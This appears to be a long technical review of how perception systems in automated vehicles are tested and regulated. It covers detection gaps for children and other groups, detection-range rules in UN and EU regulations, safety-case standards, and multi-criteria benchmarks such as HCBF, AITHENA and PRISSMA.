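Even if size explained the whole gap in detection between children and adults, children would still be in more danger. Suppose an adult 40 m away appears 85 pixels tall in a camera image. A child 1.1 m tall at the same distance would appear 55 pixels tall, the same as an adult about 62 m away. Matching people by height in the image would therefore compare a child at 40 m with an adult at 62 m. This can show whether the detector has a problem with children beyond their size, but to find out whether it detects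 them in time, the auditor should match people by distance on the road.

The audit may also understate the gap at long range because it included only people at least 50 pixels tall. With this camera, that rule would exclude such a child beyond 44 m and an adult beyond 68 m.

Simulation lets researchers change one factor at a time. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, 2024) tested the camera detector DETR in CARLA with different pedestrian models. DETR did worse on children than on adults, while sex and skin tone made little difference. Close to the vehicle, its confidence in correct detections was about the same for children and adults, which is consistent with size explaining the gap. The skin-tone comparison used only one pedestrian model per tone, and clothes covered everything except the face and hands.

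The same team found that skin-tone results can easily change with the choice of images. In FACET, a large collection of photographs made for fairness tests, the object detector DETR generally did better on people with lighter skin. When the team kept only photographs in which everyone had the same skin tone, DETR did better on people with darker skin by most measures. The other people in a photograph may therefore affect the comparison.

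Wilson and colleagues still found the gap in box placement after removing partly hidden people (74.6% against 62.1%). In a separate test of one detector, the gap also appeared by day but reversed at night, when only 15 people had darker skin. The evidence does not support a general claim that camera detectors miss people with darker skin more often, but it is too limited to rule out a gap at night.

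Uncertain labels make these audits harder. In an early labelling trial, the same annotator often gave different answers for the same small image. Such random mistakes put some people in the wrong group and make a real gap look smaller. At night, annotators can probably identify skin tone most easily for people in good light, so an audit may leave out the people who are hardest to see.

All the pose gaps kept the same direction when Khoshkdahan and colleagues included only people more than 110 pixels tall. The higher miss rate for women at night has less support because it has not been tested with a comparable control for size. Women are shorter on average, and their clothing may also differ, so either could explain part of the gap.

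### What would count as fair

The audits mostly compare miss rates across groups. Equal miss rates satisfy a criterion known as equal opportunity, but a detector can meet it by getting worse for everyone. In the CARLA test, the largest difference in average recall between body sizes fell from 9.45 points in clear air to 4.95 in the thickest fog, even though the fog made detection worse.

The results from Li and colleagues also show that a detector with a smaller age gap can miss more children. The pedestrian detector CSP had the smallest gap, 12.7 points, but missed 50% of children. Faster R-CNN had a gap of 20.8 points but missed only 26%, so choosing CSP for its smaller gap would leave almost twice as many children undetected.

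Equal detection distance is more relevant to braking than equal miss rates, but the two can conflict. Suppose the children in the earlier example were, on average, further from the vehicle than the adults. For simplicity, assume each detector finds everyone in a group up to a fixed distance and nobody beyond it.

| Detector | Finds adults up to | Finds children up to | Adults missed | Children missed |
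|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 m | 30 m | 10% | 40% |
| Equal distance | 40 m | 40 m | 10% | 20% |
| Equal miss rates | 30 m | 35 m | 30% | 30% |
| Longest range | 60 m | 45 m | 2% | 14% |

The second detector detects adults and children equally well at every distance, but its overall miss rates for the two groups differ. The third has equal miss rates only because it detects children from further away than adults. The fourth is unequal on both measures, yet it is the best of the four at detecting each group.

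A third criterion sets a minimum detection distance for every group. Uber's SUV in Tempe needed about 42 m to stop from 72 km/h. If that were the minimum, only the last detector would pass. At 54 km/h, with prompt, hard braking, the stopping distance is about 24 m, and the original detector would also pass, although it detects adults from 10 m farther away than children. A minimum can therefore allow a large gap between groups.

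For safety, minimum detection performance for every group should take priority over equality between groups, because detecting one group later doesn't benefit any other. Auditors can then investigate any remaining gap, including whether better training or sensors would reduce it. Engineers can't just set a lower confidence threshold for children, because the vehicle would first have to identify which uncertain detections were children. Lowering the threshold for everyone would produce more false detections.

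Testing a minimum detection distance requires video showing when the system first detects each person. The audits of age, skin tone and pose scored single images. The test also requires enough people in every group. Even if a detector found all 300 independently sampled children, the auditor could be 95% confident only that its true miss rate for children was below about 1%.

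## What laws and technical standards require of perception

One vehicle regulation sets a minimum detection distance in metres. Most newer rules instead require the whole vehicle to drive safely and leave the manufacturer to show that its perception system is good enough. The two approaches require different tests.

### A detection range in metres

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself on motorway-like roads while the driver stays ready to take over. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to UN treaty records. The original text allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

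A manufacturer must declare how far ahead the system can detect, and the permitted top speed depends on that distance. The first two columns of the next table come from the regulation, and the others are calculated from the braking rate of 5 m/s² that the regulation uses to set the distances.

| Top speed | Minimum forward detection range | Distance needed for braking | Time left before braking must start |
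|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 28 m | 1.1 s |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 49 m | 0.5 s |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 77 m | 0.5 s |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 130 m | 0.5 s |

Above 60 km/h, the system has about half a second to detect a stationary car, decide and begin braking. A good nuScenes score is no evidence that a detector meets the required detection range at motorway speeds, because nuScenes does not score detections beyond 50 m.

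The regulation defines detection range as the distance at which the system can "reliably recognise a target", allowing for the ageing of its sensors, but it doesn't give a figure for "reliably". A technical service, the test body that works for the approval authority, checks the declared distance on a track. Even if a detector found the target in time in ten out of ten runs, its true miss rate could be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence).

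Regulation 157 also requires the system to detect conditions that shorten its detection range, such as fog, and to respond by slowing down or handing control back to the driver. AP does not measure this ability. The regulation would not apply to Tesla's Full Self-Driving, because a driver must supervise it. Full Self-Driving is now under investigation for failing to detect such conditions.

Other numbers apply to the car's response. When a slower vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision if the time-to-collision (TTC) exceeds

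v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. The clock starts when the other vehicle's front wheel is 30 cm inside the lane. At a closing speed of 30 km/h, the limit is 1.04 seconds, or a gap of 8.7 m. The duty applies only if the sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. A lidar that scans ten times a second records about seven scans in that time, so the perception system has to recognise the manoeuvre from very little data.

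### European rules for driverless vehicles

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of vehicles that need no driver. It covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a fixed route, as well as automated valet parking. It is in force, and its latest consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026.

The regulation's list of things the vehicle may have to detect is broader than any leading benchmark's set of classes. The list includes wheelchair users, lost cargo, road works, emergency vehicles and police officers. The regulation also treats missed and false detections as a safety problem even when no component has failed, but it does not set a general minimum for recall or detection range.

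The numbers again describe what the vehicle must achieve:

| Situation | What the vehicle must do |
|---|---|
| Vehicle cuts in, closing speed 30 km/h | Avoid a collision if TTC is above 0.94 s |
| The same, with standing or unbelted passengers on board | Avoid a collision if TTC is above 1.9 s |
| Visible pedestrian crosses at up to 5 km/h | Avoid a collision at speeds up to 60 km/h |
| Visible cyclist crosses at up to 15 km/h | The same |
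| Hidden pedestrian or cyclist crosses | Cut the impact speed by at least 20 km/h |

The second row is more lenient because hard braking could injure standing passengers. A shuttle bus may therefore detect some cut-ins later than a car and still comply. Manufacturers can depart from these parameters if they document their assumptions and show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk.

Uber's SUV in Tempe was travelling at 72 km/h, so the 60 km/h criterion for pedestrians would not have applied to it. A general duty to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions would still have covered it. ETSC, the European Transport Safety Council, criticised the draft regulation for focusing its tests on other vehicles even though the regulation also covers city driving. The adopted criteria for crossing pedestrians don't distinguish children from adults, so testing against them alone would not reveal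 the gaps between the two groups that auditors have found.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) comes closer to a test of perception, but only for valet parking. The manufacturer must declare the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Testers then place such an object behind a bend, at the top and bottom of ramps and in a parking space. The definition sets no minimum size, but the approval authority sets the pass criteria, so it can reject a declaration that leaves out small children. The amendment also lifted the limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year, but only for valet parking.

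### The new UN rules

In June 2026, a UN forum approved two closely related regulations for automated driving on all kinds of road. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Regulation 185 was still pending in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified its members of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. It will be adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) forecast that the rules would enter into force within about a month, which was wrong for Regulation 185. The Global Technical Regulation takes effect only through each country's own law.

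The vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News. This standard applies to driving as a whole, so it does not legally require judging detectors by human errors in distance or direction, as Mori proposes. The January 2026 draft required the system to detect and respond to relevant objects and events but contained no quantitative performance requirements, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

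The rules rely instead on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Manufacturers must also run an audited safety management system and monitor their vehicles after release. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page that collects UN session reports, quotes a co-chair of the drafting group as saying that the rules depend more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass marks.

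As a result, the detection ranges in Regulation 157 could apply to fewer systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposal to exempt lane-keeping systems already approved under the new regulation. Their manufacturers would then have to justify a detection range in the safety case instead of meeting the fixed table. That could be stricter or more lenient, depending on how closely the authority examines the argument. GlobalAutoRegs lists a guidance document of 13 November 2026 meant to make such assessments more consistent.

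### Britain, the United States and China

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act, passed in May 2024, requires self-driving vehicles to be able to drive themselves "safely and legally". Ministers must issue safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act doesn't specify a detection distance or miss rate. Companies commit an offence if they withhold safety information or give false safety information. The government planned to implement the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

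As of March 2026, the United States had no federal regulation specifically for automated driving, according to Sidley. Congress was considering the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill to clarify and expand NHTSA's powers. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that the United States would need its own process to bring the UN text into domestic law. Federal law also requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, whereas a safety case leaves much to judgement. For now, NHTSA acts mainly after vehicles are released, through crash reports, investigations and recalls.

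According to GlobalAutoRegs, China told the UN working group in January 2026 that its national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. A separate mandatory Chinese standard, GB 44497-2024, took effect the same month and covers data recorders for automated driving.

| Rules | Number for perception | Demand on the whole vehicle | Duty to document, record or explain |
|---|---|---|---|
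| UN Regulation 157 | Detection range of 46 to 150 m | Avoid specified collisions | Safety documents and event records |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Only the declared object size for valet parking | Avoid specified collisions; no unreasonable risk | Safety documents, event records and reports from use |
| New UN rules | None in the January draft | Match a competent driver | Safety case, event records and monitoring |
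| UK Act | None | Drive safely and legally | Truthful safety information |
| US federal rules | None for automated driving | No safety defects | Crash reports |
| Chinese rules | None in the UN draft they build on | Based on the UN draft, with more detail | Data recorder |

### The AI Act and its indirect effect

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets strict requirements for high-risk AI, including on data quality, documentation, transparency, accuracy and robustness, but they don't apply directly to a car's perception system. Article 2(2) exempts vehicles covered by the EU's approval rules from most of the Act. Instead, the Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules about AI "safety components".

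It is not obvious which vehicle systems count as safety components. In *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) examined the EU AI Act while it was still a proposal. They point out that EU machinery law defines a safety component as something the product can function without, such as an emergency stop. A driverless car can't function without perception, so perception would fall outside that definition. The proposal's definition was broader and included any component whose failure endangers people. Fernández Llorca and colleagues argue that lawmakers should specify which vehicle systems count.

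The paper also compares current vehicle tests with wider demands on trustworthy AI, such as security, transparency, robustness and fairness. It grew out of a workshop with 21 academics and offers expert judgement and a literature review rather than new test results. Older vehicle rules set a few test conditions and a pass mark for each, while newer ones set requirements for a whole range of conditions and let authorities retest production vehicles.

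Tests in a wider range of conditions are only useful if they resemble real traffic. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that manufacturers could tune a system to recognise the standard test dummies without making it reliable for pedestrians with different clothes and appearances. Testers therefore have to show that a dummy represents real people in the sensor data.

### What the technical standards add

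Technical standards describe how to do this work. They are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them, but a manufacturer can use them to show an authority that its methods follow accepted practice.

- ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise although nothing is broken. A camera in low sun may work exactly as designed and still miss a cyclist. The standard has engineers look for such weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, and then test both known and unknown dangerous situations.
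- ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this thinking to AI. It connects safety requirements for the vehicle to requirements for the trained model and its data.
- ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the design and testing of whole automated driving systems.
- UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, lists what a safety case should address, including perception, and how assessors should check it.

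None of the four sets a universal miss rate. A suitable value depends on the vehicle's speed, its route and its other safeguards. This flexibility is reasonable, but it means that following a standard doesn't prove a detector is good enough, and the manufacturer still has to derive a miss rate and justify it.

### From a hazard to evidence about a detector

Suppose a driverless car travels at 60 km/h on an unlit road, and a pedestrian in dark clothes crosses at 5 km/h. The European pedestrian criterion requires the car to avoid hitting her, but its detector may report her too late even if no component has failed.

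The first part of the perception requirement is a distance. The braking values below come from the EU's cut-in rule, and the other values are invented.

| What the car needs to do | Distance at 60 km/h |
|---|---|
| Brake to a stop at 6 m/s² | 23.1 m |
| Start the brakes and build up force (0.25 s) | 4.2 m |
| Confirm the pedestrian and predict her path (0.5 s) | 8.3 m |
| Allow for errors in distance and leave a gap | 2 m |
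| Total | About 38 m |

At 38 m, the car is 2.3 seconds away from the pedestrian's path. If it is on course to hit her in the middle of a 3.5 m wide lane, she is still 1.4 m outside the lane at this point. The detector must therefore report her sideways speed as well as her position.

The requirement also needs a failure rate. EU Regulation 2022/1426 suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative limit for the whole vehicle. Suppose the manufacturer allots a tenth of that to this hazard, expects one such crossing every 100 hours, and estimates that one late detection in 100 would be fatal. The permitted rate of late detections is then

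10⁻⁸ / (0.01 × 0.01) = 10⁻⁴

or one in 10,000 crossings.

To support this rate with 95% confidence, the manufacturer would need about 30,000 independent crossings without a late detection. At one crossing every 100 hours, that would take three million hours of driving. No track test could provide so many crossings, so the manufacturer has to combine several kinds of evidence. It could measure detection distance on recorded night drives, repeat some crossings on a track with dummies, and use simulation to vary clothing, speed and lighting. It would also have to compare the simulated detection distances with those on the track, because a simulator that makes pedestrians too easy to see would overstate how well the system detects them.

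Using two sensors could greatly reduce the testing needed. If a camera and a lidar each detect late in 1% of crossings, and their failures are independent, both will be late in one crossing out of 10,000. About 300 crossings without a late detection would support the 1% figure for each sensor. But the manufacturer would have to prove that the failures are independent, and heavy fog can impair both sensors at once. Weather tests like those in MultiCorrupt could expose such shared failures.

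The safety case would contain the claim that the car detects crossing pedestrians in time, the calculation of the 38 m, the test results and the reasons to trust the tests. It would also have to include the software version, the confidence threshold and the computer used, because changing any of them could invalidate the results. Average precision can't be used in this calculation because it doesn't show how many pedestrians the detector found by 38 m. The testers could get that number from the same test data by sorting the results by distance and time.

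After release, the manufacturer must check its assumptions against real driving. If crossings occurred every 10 hours instead of the assumed 100, the permitted rate would fall to one late detection in 100,000, and the original evidence would no longer be sufficient.

### Whether to regulate the component or the vehicle

Regulators could write the 38 m into law, or they could require only that the car doesn't hit the pedestrian. The main argument against a fixed perception limit is that other parts of the vehicle can compensate for a weaker sensor. Two invented cars approaching a stationary vehicle at 60 km/h illustrate this:

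| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection range | 40 m | 50 m |
| Time before braking starts | 0.3 s | 1.5 s |
| Braking | 7 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| Distance needed to stop | 25 m | 53 m |

If detection range were the only requirement, Regulation 157's 46 m minimum would exclude car A, which can stop with 15 m to spare, and admit car B, which would hit the vehicle. But the regulation also requires a car to stop behind a stationary vehicle, so it would reject car B too.

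Component rules are also hard to apply to end-to-end systems, which may have no object list to test. A UN follow-up group has put such systems on the agenda for its meeting in The Hague that starts on 7 December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

There are also good arguments for component tests. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental organisation, recommends in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) that testers evaluate each function, including scene understanding, as well as the vehicle's overall behaviour, in simulation, on test tracks and in real traffic. It also recommends that authorities keep updating and randomising the test scenarios so that manufacturers can't prepare for a fixed set. The report draws on a January 2023 roundtable, so it predates the new UN rules, but its advice is just as relevant now.

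Security is another reason to look inside the vehicle. Small changes to a stop sign can make a neural network mistake it for a different sign. Fernández Llorca and colleagues recommend giving independent auditors confidential access to the network, because an attacker who knows how it works can find stronger attacks. Most of the attacks they reviewed worked on isolated components or test vehicles, and researchers generally assume that the known failures on public roads were not deliberate. The threat to ordinary traffic is therefore uncertain, but a short track test would be unlikely to reveal it.

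A proposal presented to a UN group on AI would require manufacturers to have an audited management system for data and model development, but would not regulate the component or its performance, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Such audits can uncover careless work, but they can't replace measuring performance, because a well-organised company can still produce a detector that misses children.

The evidence favours a legal pass mark for the whole vehicle, with component measurements that the authority can inspect. SparseDrive often crashed into vehicles it had detected, so a perception score would have been a poor pass mark. But the pedestrian example would need 30,000 crossings if testers measured only the vehicle's overall behaviour. Fixed perception limits make most sense where nothing else can compensate, for example if the car can't stop within its sensor range even with its best brakes.

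### Explanations in law and in recommendations

The vehicle rules described here require manufacturers to explain the system's design and safety measures to the authority, but none requires a saliency map or any other explanation of an individual detection. A manufacturer can document its sensors, tests and safeguards thoroughly without knowing why its neural network missed a particular pedestrian.

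Recording requirements come closer to providing an explanation of an event, but the records can be very sparse. Under EU Regulation 2022/1426, the vehicle must store events such as a collision or the start of emergency braking, with the reason "as appropriate". The list of required data doesn't include the objects the perception system reported. Timestamps need only be accurate to within one second, whereas Uber's software in Tempe changed its classification of the woman within a tenth of a second. An investigator with only the required data could not have reconstructed the sequence of classifications.

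A May 2026 proposal for the Global Technical Regulation, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), specifies images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after. That window would have covered the whole Tempe sequence, but images don't show how the software classified what was in front of the cameras. The January draft also required manufacturers to supply information for interpreting the stored data, according to Sidley.

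Passengers have few rights to an explanation. The EU rules require the vehicle to give its occupants the information they need for safe operation, which could mean a warning that it is about to stop. The rules do not require it to explain why it braked. The AI Act creates a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk AI, in uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, but this does not extend to a car's perception.

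The ITF report recommends designing AI systems so that they can explain how specific inputs lead to specific decisions. This advice to governments has no legal force. If lawmakers adopted it, they would also need to require a test of whether the explanations accurately reflect how the system makes decisions, or a manufacturer could comply with convincing but misleading saliency maps.

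## Benchmarks that combine several criteria

A combined benchmark measures the same system on several criteria, then either merges the results into one score or sets a minimum for each. It is meant to help an engineer choose between detectors when none does best on all the tests described so far. For example, one detector may find the most pedestrians, another may be the fastest, and a third may have the most faithful explanations.

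### The Human-Centered Benchmarking Framework

The Human-Centered Benchmarking Framework (HCBF), introduced in June 2026, compares models on accuracy, robustness, explainability and efficiency. Efficiency combines the number of parameters, the amount of computation and the latency, each rescaled so that the best model in the comparison gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The framework's tests cover models that detect drowsiness by using a camera inside the car to classify the driver's eyes as open or closed.

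The June version compared four small neural networks and added up their results with different weights for three deployment scenarios. The "Safety" scenario weighted accuracy and robustness at 30% each, and explainability and efficiency at 20% each. The "Deployment" scenario weighted efficiency at 35%, accuracy at 25%, and robustness and explainability at 20% each. The "Balanced" scenario weighted all four at 25%.

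| Model | Safety | Deployment | Balanced | Share of all possible weightings in which it ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.8604 | 0.8795 | 0.8508 | 74.6% |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 0.7920 | 0.7687 | 0.7659 | 0.06% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 0.7625 | 0.6603 | 0.7099 | 14.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.7407 | 0.6698 | 0.7096 | 10.9% |

The top two models kept their places in all three scenarios, and only DeiT-Tiny and EfficientNet-B0 swapped. The last column comes from a later check of 176,851 sets of weights, varied in steps of one percentage point. Each of the 24 possible orders of the four models occurred with at least one set.

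That check also shows which models belong to the Pareto set. A model is in this set if no other model is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Any model that ranks first under some weighting that gives every criterion a positive weight must be in the set. All four models did so, so they all belong to it.

ShuffleNetV2 won under the Safety weights even though the scores imply that it averaged 0.90 on accuracy and robustness, against 0.97 for DeiT-Tiny. They also imply that it averaged 0.80 on explainability and efficiency, against 0.45 for DeiT-Tiny, so it won largely by being small and efficient. If the weights are equal within each pair, accuracy and robustness would need about 83% of the total weight before DeiT-Tiny moved ahead. The June version did recommend DeiT-Tiny to anyone who treats robustness as a hard requirement.

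### When no model passes

A revised version of the framework added two models and harder tests. The next table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. The last two columns show scores on RT-BENE, a dataset of colour images of people blinking, before and after the models were retrained on images of other people from the same dataset.

| Model | Original images | Mild noise added | RT-BENE, before retraining | RT-BENE, after retraining |
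|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Large | 0.979 | 0.461 | 0.547 | 0.646 |
| EfficientFormer-L1 | 0.978 | 0.521 | 0.593 | 0.639 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 0.975 | 0.969 | 0.744 | 0.704 |
| RepViT-M1.0 | 0.963 | 0.656 | 0.580 | 0.567 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.963 | 0.277 | 0.500 | 0.650 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.957 | 0.461 | 0.232 | 0.713 |

On the original images, the models perform almost equally well. With mild noise, MobileNetV3-Large and ShuffleNetV2 classified every open eye as closed, so a drowsiness monitor using either would sound a constant alarm. On RT-BENE, ShuffleNetV2 went from last place to first after retraining. The comparison covers only 11 people, so ShuffleNetV2's lead over DeiT-Tiny may be chance, but its improvement over its earlier result is far too large to be.

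The revised version replaces the single score with minimum requirements. A model must process both eyes within 33.3 ms on a small onboard computer, which is fast enough for 30 images a second. It must also classify at least half of the blinks and half of the open eyes correctly under every tested alteration of the RT-BENE images, and it must not give almost the same answer for every image.

Only MobileNetV3-Large and ShuffleNetV2 were fast enough, and both failed the second requirement. The other four models failed both requirements, so the framework selected none, whereas a weighted score would still have ranked one first. DeiT-Tiny came closest to meeting the second requirement, but it missed 69% of blinks under severe noise. Such noise is arguably harsher than anything a working car camera produces, but requiring a model to get only half of each class right is very lenient.

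The explanation results are much weaker evidence. The framework used RISE, the method for image classifiers on which D-RISE is based. As the highlighted areas were deleted, the models kept on average between 58% and 91% of their original response, where lower is better. Insertion was harder to score because the formula divides by the difference between the model's response to the full image and its response to a blank one. A model with two classes must classify even a blank image as "open" or "closed". If it classifies the blank image as "closed" with near certainty, restoring a closed eye hardly changes its response, so the divisor is close to zero. Depending on the model, the insertion score was usable for 18% to 89% of the 500 images, and only 49 images had a usable score for all six models. The images came from five people, too few for any difference between two models to reach the usual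 threshold of statistical significance.

### From the driver's eyes to the road

The framework's structure would work for road perception, but nearly all of its measurements would have to change.

| Part of the test | Camera watching the driver | Road perception |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Is this eye open or closed? | Which people and objects does the system report early enough to brake, and where? |
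| Robustness | Brightness, blur and noise | Also fog, snow, and missing or misaligned sensors |
| Efficiency | Time to process two small images | Time from sensor to object list, including in busy scenes |
| Explainability | One map per image | One map per object, including missed objects |
| Minimum requirements | Half of each class correct | Limits derived from braking distance and how often the hazard occurs |

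A road version would also need criteria that the framework lacks, such as whether the system detects children as reliably as adults and how its errors affect the planner. Despite its name, the framework measured the faithfulness of its explanations but included no study of how people use them or whether they help an operator.

### AITHENA and PRISSMA

The EU-funded project AITHENA worked on road perception directly. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, it set out to propose performance indicators for explainable AI and to study the trade-offs between them. Its conclusions are in *Lessons learned and policy recommendations* (Wijbenga, Linden and colleagues, 2025), a report the project put online in January 2026.

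For perception, they report that high-scoring models got significantly worse in bad weather or when sensors were misaligned. They reasonably conclude that standard benchmarks are not enough to indicate real-world safety, although a drop in detection performance is not itself a measurement of safety. They also found that a system can produce saliency maps and uncertainty estimates while it runs, which adds little computing time.

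Till Beemelmanns, one of the report's contributors, also led the 2026 experiments on the detector CMT. Beemelmanns and colleagues improved CMT's calibration and robustness without lowering its NDS, which suggests that the criteria conflict less than a weighted score implies. But the masked training that helped CMT made BEVFusion worse, so an engineer can't assume that improving one criterion won't worsen another.

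AITHENA also asked people what they wanted from automated vehicles, and many wanted to know what the sensors detect and how confident the vehicle is. Wijbenga and colleagues recommend that certification require evidence from a defined set of adverse conditions, and that vehicles log uncertainty and explanation data for use after a crash, but they do not set pass marks. The list of reported objects would be a more useful first record than saliency maps that may not be faithful to the model. European law does not yet require vehicles to store this list.

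The French project PRISSMA, which ran from 2021 to 2024, developed a test procedure that any automated driving function could go through. As Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, in *Tests and Audit Requirements*, describe it, the procedure has three stages:

1. Scenario generation. Testers define where the vehicle is meant to operate and which objects and events it must respond to. From these they derive scenarios, adverse conditions and the ground truth they will need.
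2. Scenario execution. A simulator or test track runs each algorithm under each condition and records the results. Problems found at this stage lead to changes in the scenarios.
3. Evaluation. Testers calculate separate measures for the component, the whole system and its behaviour in difficult scenarios.

For a camera system, the component measures are the usual ones for detection and tracking. The system measures include time-to-collision, the braking needed to avoid a crash, and how long the system takes to detect something. For difficult scenarios, testers look at how well performance holds up in bad weather, in low light or with unexpected obstacles. The procedure keeps the three levels separate, so late braking remains visible even when a detector has good AP. However, it gives no rule for choosing between detectors when different ones do best at different levels.

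Régnier and colleagues also adjust the amount of testing to the danger. They call for an audit and a few sample tests in ordinary scenarios, and systematic testing in scenarios where the vehicle should avoid a crash but might fail to. They see no proven benefit in testing crashes that the vehicle can neither avoid nor make less severe. Excluding those crashes needs care, because Cruise's car made its worst perception errors after the impact, and a test that stopped at the collision would have missed them.

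### Three detectors and two sets of weights

The table below gives invented scores out of 100 for three detectors on four criteria. "Found in time" is the percentage of pedestrians detected by the time the car must brake, and speed is 100 minus the delay in milliseconds. The last two columns show the scores combined using HCBF's Safety and Deployment weights, with "found in time" counted as accuracy.

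| Detector | Found in time | Robustness | Explanation | Speed | Safety total | Deployment total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97 | 92 | 60 | 55 | 79.7 | 73.9 |
| B | 92 | 82 | 62 | 70 | 78.6 | 76.3 |
| C | 85 | 68 | 65 | 90 | 76.9 | 79.4 |

The order is A, B, C with one set of weights and C, B, A with the other. Neither set is absurd, and a company could look at the results and then choose the set that favors its product.

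All three detectors are in the Pareto set, because A leads on two criteria, C leads on the other two, and B beats each of them on at least one. If B had a speed of 50 and an explanation score of 58, A would beat it on all four criteria, and the engineer could discard B without discussing weights. This rarely happens when there are many criteria, because almost every detector does well on at least one.

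Using minimum requirements instead of weights leads to a different choice. Suppose the vehicle needs a detector that finds at least 90% of pedestrians in time, has a robustness score of at least 75, and takes no more than 40 ms. A is too slow at 45 ms, and C misses too many pedestrians. Only B qualifies, although it did not rank first with either set of weights. If the pedestrian requirement rises to 95%, none of the three qualifies, and the right decision is to keep improving them or to limit where the vehicle drives.

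Rescaling can also change the ranking, even with fixed weights. Suppose the testers score speed as HCBF scores efficiency, with 100 for the fastest detector and 0 for the slowest. With the Deployment weights, C still wins and A comes last. Then someone enters detector D, which takes 300 ms and gets 0 for speed. D can't total more than 65, even with perfect scores elsewhere, but it brings the other speed scores closer together, to 88 for A, 93 for B and 100 for C. The totals become 85.4, 84.4 and 82.9, and A now wins. A fixed scale, such as milliseconds against a stated limit, avoids this problem.

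### Paying for missed pedestrians with speed

Critics of weighted sums object that a gain on one criterion can offset a loss on any other. With the Deployment weights above, a detector that misses one more pedestrian in every 100 keeps the same total score if it also runs 0.7 ms faster. At 60 km/h, a car travels about 1.2 cm in that time, which is too little to justify missing more pedestrians.

Established scores allow similar trade-offs. In the nuScenes Detection Score, a detector can make up for losing one percentage point of mAP by lowering its average velocity error by 0.05 m/s, as long as that error is below the 1 m/s cap. Defenders of weighted sums can reply that every design involves trade-offs. They can also fairly say that publishing the weights lets others criticise them, but openness doesn't make this trade-off a good one.

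Minimum requirements prevent the worst trade-offs, but they can disqualify a system over a small difference. A missed the 40 ms limit by 5 ms, which is 8 cm of travel at 60 km/h, and was rejected even though it finds five more pedestrians in every 100 than B. Such a limit is justified if the vehicle discards outputs that arrive late. Otherwise, it is better to include the delay in the detection measure by counting a pedestrian as found only if the planner receives the detection before the car must brake. Speed then matters exactly as much as it affects braking and needs no separate weight. Streaming accuracy applies the same idea to AP.

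A pass also depends on the size of the test. If B's 92% comes from 300 pedestrians, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 89 to 95%, so the test hasn't shown that B meets the 90% requirement. With the same result on about 700 pedestrians, the lower end would reach 90%. A sensible rule compares that lower end with the requirement, which also gives manufacturers a reason to run larger tests.

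### How much an explanation score should count

Explanation scores are less reliable than accuracy scores, but a weighted sum doesn't account for this. With the Safety weights, A leads B by 1.1 points, and a 5.5-point change in one explanation score would erase that lead. A difference that large could come from the choice of test or from the detector's initial confidence. In HCBF, most of the images couldn't be used to compare all six models on insertion.

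A benchmark could make explanations a separate pass-or-fail requirement for systems that display or log them, since leaving them out altogether would give manufacturers no reason to test them. The saliency map would have to change when the network's weights are randomised and find a clue that the testers planted in the training data. A detector that passes would get no extra credit for a higher deletion score. This would keep misleading maps away from operators and investigators without basing the choice of detector on an uncertain score.

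### Training for the test

Manufacturers can train a system for any published target, and a combined score can make this easier because they can work on whichever criterion requires the least effort to improve. For example, under the Deployment weights, cutting the delay by 10 ms raises the score as much as finding 14 more pedestrians in every 100.

Training for a benchmark's target can be useful if the improvement carries over to the road, for example if a detector trained on simulated fog then works better in real fog. But it is hard to tell such an improvement from one that exists only in the test. For example, retraining moved ShuffleNetV2 from last to first on ordinary RT-BENE images, but under ten of the altered conditions the retrained model still gave nearly the same answer for every image.

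Minimum requirements make it harder to get a high combined score by doing well on one easy criterion, but manufacturers can also train their systems to meet them. Keeping some test conditions secret helps, but it prevents outsiders from checking the test. Publishing each set of conditions after it is retired would partly solve this problem.

### Reporting results on cards

A benchmark can also report its results without combining them. A model card is a short standard document about one AI model, and a data card is the equivalent for a dataset. AITHENA's model card covers the model's design, training data, intended use, measured performance and known risks, as well as ethical questions such as bias and privacy. The data card records where the data came from, how the developers processed it and what its limits are. Wijbenga and colleagues recommend requiring both throughout the automotive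 supply chain.

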